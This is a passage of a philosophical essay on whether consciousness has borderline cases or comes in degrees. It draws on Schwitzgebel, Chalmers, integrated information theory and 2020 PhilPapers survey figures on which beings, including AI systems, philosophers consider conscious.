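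Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to say which animal would have just a penny's worth of consciousness. A lizard can see a complicated scene, so if it sees anything consciously, it probably sees more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails, which have fairly rich senses. Only something with very simple senses could have such simple experience, and Schwitzgebel notes that this reasoning led Chalmers to the thermostat. An all-or-nothing view can therefore end up crediting very simple machines with experience.

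This objection assumes that an animal that experiences anything experiences about as much as it can detect. But people respond to hidden arrows they never consciously see, and their brain stems respond to blood pressure they never feel. A snail might similarly detect light, touch and smells without experiencing them, and feel only a single dull discomfort when something injures it. The Luminous Penny View is therefore more plausible for simple animals than Schwitzgebel allows, although it still doesn't explain why the discomfort would appear at one exact point in evolution.

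Schwitzgebel admits that someone who is certain there are no borderline cases of consciousness could reverse his argument and conclude that experience doesn't depend on gradual physical processes. Simon similarly says that materialists rely on "conscious" being vague. The choice is between the claim that experience depends on gradual processes in the brain and the claim that it has no borderline cases. There is a lot of evidence for the first from anaesthetics, injuries and sleep. The main evidence for the second is that people can't imagine a borderline case.

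### The demand to imagine it

Schwitzgebel agrees that we can't imagine what a borderline experience would be like, but he thinks it's a mistake to ask for this. In a borderline case, there isn't definitely anything it is like, so any definite experience you imagine won't be a borderline case. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. You wouldn't see anyone who was borderline bald, but you shouldn't conclude that there were no such people.

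Schwitzgebel also compares the difficulty of imagining borderline experience to that of a pupil who first hears of a number whose square is −1. She can't picture that many sheep or find the number on the number line, but the mathematics contains no contradiction and physicists use it. Mathematicians can define such a number and calculate with it, but Schwitzgebel can't yet do the same for borderline experience, because nobody knows which theory of consciousness is correct. If global workspace theory were known to be true, a scientist could point to a workspace slightly too small for definite consciousness, explain how it worked and find animals that had one. He expects that people would then gradually stop feeling they had to imagine the case from the inside.

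Schwitzgebel replies to Antony that we may not fully understand the word "conscious". In 1500, people might have thought that there was a continuous range of metals from lead to gold, and that everything was either alive or not. They were wrong about both, but their words still referred to gold and to living things. Antony suggests that people might one day change their concept of consciousness in this way, so he and Schwitzgebel may not disagree much.

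Another argument that consciousness, unlike baldness, has no borderline cases assumes what it is supposed to prove. Once you know how much hair a man has, you know everything relevant, and calling him bald is partly a choice about words. A snail, by contrast, seems either to feel something or not, whatever words we choose, because its own point of view settles the question. But its point of view can settle the question only if it definitely has one, and a borderline case of consciousness would also be a borderline case of having a point of view.

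A related objection is that some men are closer to being borderline bald than others, while all conscious states seem equally conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that a car and a bus are equally clear examples of a vehicle, but a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline one. He concludes that consciousness could likewise have borderline cases even if no clearly conscious state is closer to the border than another.

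Schwitzgebel's borderline cases lie partway along a continuum, but David Papineau describes a different kind of indeterminacy. Suppose a people with a word for whale oil start using a petroleum product that looks the same and burns as well. It may never have been settled whether their word meant only oil from whales or any oil that looked and burned like it. Papineau thinks it may similarly be unsettled whether "conscious" refers to a biological state or a functional one. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, defends a similar position. On this view, a silicon copy of a brain could be an indeterminate case, since it would have the functional state but not the biological one. A calculator has neither, so this kind of indeterminacy doesn't apply to it.

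### One scale or several

Doctors often speak of levels of consciousness, with coma at the bottom and full wakefulness at the top. In 2016, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that states of consciousness can't all be placed on one scale because they differ along several dimensions. For example, a woman having a vivid dream may see a crowded street but be unable to answer a question from someone in the room. A patient with a brain injury may follow a simple instruction while experiencing very little. The dreamer has the richer experience, but the patient can do more with hers, so there may be no answer to which of them is more conscious.

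Even if consciousness has several dimensions, some conscious states can still be compared. A suitcase that is longer, wider and deeper than another is bigger. Similarly, a person who is wide awake may rank higher in every relevant respect than when half asleep. Comparison is harder when one state ranks higher in some respects and lower in others. With suitcases, we can still multiply the dimensions to get a volume, but nobody knows how to combine the richness of an experience with how much a person can do with it.

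Some philosophers say that it makes no sense to call one creature more conscious than another. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue on grammatical grounds that it does. A gradable adjective can be modified by words such as "more" and "slightly". "Tall" is gradable, but "prime" isn't, because one number can't be more prime than another. If "conscious" can be gradable when it refers to experience, then "Is a person more conscious than an octopus?" is a meaningful question, even if we can't answer it.

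Even if the question makes sense, we still need to know what would make one creature more conscious than another. Andrew Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* therefore analyses what it takes for the degrees of a property to count as degrees of consciousness. Many properties of conscious beings come in degrees but do not obviously qualify. A man at a concert hears louder sounds than a man in a library, but we wouldn't normally say that he is more conscious. Someone who stays awake for longer has more hours of experience, but that doesn't make her more conscious at any given moment. It is less clear whether having more vivid experiences, or more experiences at once, would make someone more conscious.

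Lee concludes that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees, but that the answer depends on which theory is true. For example, the degree could depend on Φ under integrated information theory, and on how widely the brain broadcasts a signal under global workspace theory. The question remains open for now because there are many theories. Albantakis cites a 2022 review that counted 22 based on the brain alone.

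Lopez Lopez (2024), in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, connects this question to whether consciousness arises gradually or suddenly. Experiments could help answer the second question. Schwitzgebel mentions one kind, in which a researcher shows a picture for a fraction of a second and then covers it with another image. Most people consciously see a picture that lasts 200 milliseconds and miss one that lasts 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything. Some of those cases may be borderline experiences, but they could also be definite experiences that people forget or doubt, and asking people won't show which.

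### From a person to a calculator

Suppose we go from a person down to a fish, an earthworm, a thermostat and a calculator. A fish has a brain and eyes and can learn. An earthworm has a much simpler nervous system and a small range of behaviour.

Even the ranking of the calculator and the thermostat is open to question, because the calculator makes more distinctions but controls less. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen raised the same difficulty about people.

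Four views give these answers:

| | Sharp start once a workspace is large enough | Grey area among simple animals | Experience wherever there is information | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes, very rich | Yes, with a high Φ |
| Fish | Yes or no, but nothing in between | Yes | Yes, less rich | Presumably yes |
| Earthworm | Probably no, but nothing in between | Borderline | Yes, simpler still | Presumably yes, with a lower Φ |
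| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, with three possible experiences | Only if some of its parts affect each other in a loop |
| Calculator | No | No | Yes, though it is unclear which part has it | Probably not as a whole, but its latches have a tiny amount |

Antony and Simon argue only that there is no middle answer. They could accept any column except the one with a grey area, so their arguments leave open whether a fish feels anything. Schwitzgebel doesn't commit himself to the grey area being where that column puts it. In *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* (2020), he says that consciousness might be easy to build and common in the universe, or might require nearly human intelligence. If it requires sophisticated self-awareness, apes and some birds might be the borderline cases, and the fish would have no experience.

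In the second column, consciousness decreases gradually, and the calculator still has none. Any grey area can lie entirely above the thermostat. People sometimes argue that without a sharp line, each step down the series can remove only a little experience, so some must remain at the bottom. This is the same mistake as concluding that a man with no hair isn't bald because losing one hair never makes anyone bald.

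A grey area gives another answer to Chalmers, who argued that if experience stops somewhere between complex systems and simple ones, it must either vanish suddenly or fade faster than perception. Neither has to happen if, for example, a fish definitely has experiences that match what it can perceive, there is no fact about whether an earthworm experiences anything, and a thermostat definitely experiences nothing.

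According to integrated information theory, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, and a calculator's latches are on the conscious side. Someone who argues that a calculator isn't conscious because consciousness is all or nothing must therefore also show that the calculator falls below the line.

### Why degrees of thinking are easier to accept

Degrees of thinking are easier to understand than degrees of consciousness. Rapaport put people and calculators on a single spectrum of thinking, and few philosophers would find that as puzzling as a spectrum with half-experiences in the middle. We can describe what someone in the middle of the thinking spectrum can do. A child may be able to add two small numbers but not carry, or carry but not explain why. "Sort of" may be the most accurate answer to whether she can add, and we can see why without imagining what adding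 is like for her.

Thinking depends on things that vary by degree, as baldness depends on how much hair a man has, but Antony couldn't find anything like this for consciousness. You could rank creatures by how many mental abilities they have, how well those abilities work together, or how many kinds of problem they can deal with. IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* makes a similar point about perception. When we say an animal perceives something, we are thinking of sense organs and some information processing, and both have many borderline cases.

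These rankings could still conflict, since a calculator is better than any dog at long division but worse at most other tasks. And if Strawson, or Horgan and Tienson, are right that thought depends on experience, thinking can't be easier to divide into degrees than experience is. In that case, the child who can nearly add would still be thinking, because she has experience. But a machine would be halfway to thinking only if it were halfway to having experience, or if some of its other abilities counted toward thinking even without experience. Hauser and Rosenthal don't face this problem because they allow thinking without experience.

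### The PhilPapers survey

In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* summarises the results. One question was about which groups have at least some conscious members, and about 1,090 philosophers answered it.

| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
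| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% | 27.1% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% | 13.1% |
| AI systems of 2020 | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14.2% |
| Particles | 2.0% | 89.1% | 8.9% |

The share of philosophers who consider a group conscious falls steadily from cats to fish, flies, worms and plants. This could happen even if every philosopher believed in a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious things, as long as they drew it in different places. The decline therefore doesn't show that philosophers think consciousness itself comes in degrees.

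Flies and worms are also the animals that the most philosophers neither accepted nor rejected as conscious. They would be natural borderline cases, but a philosopher who thinks a worm either definitely feels something or definitely doesn't, and has no idea which, would also give neither answer.

Surprisingly few respondents thought that particles were conscious. According to *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021), about a quarter of the philosophers who reject physicalism, the view that everything is physical, are panpsychists. In a separate question on consciousness, 7.5% of respondents accepted or leaned towards panpsychism, nearly four times the share who thought that particles were conscious. Some of these panpsychists may think that particles have only something simpler than experience, or that the basic conscious thing is the universe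 as a whole.

Only 3.4% of the philosophers surveyed thought that any AI systems of 2020 were conscious, though those systems could already translate languages and beat the best human players at Go. The survey had no question about thermostats or calculators, but it would be surprising if more of the philosophers had said that a pocket calculator was conscious.
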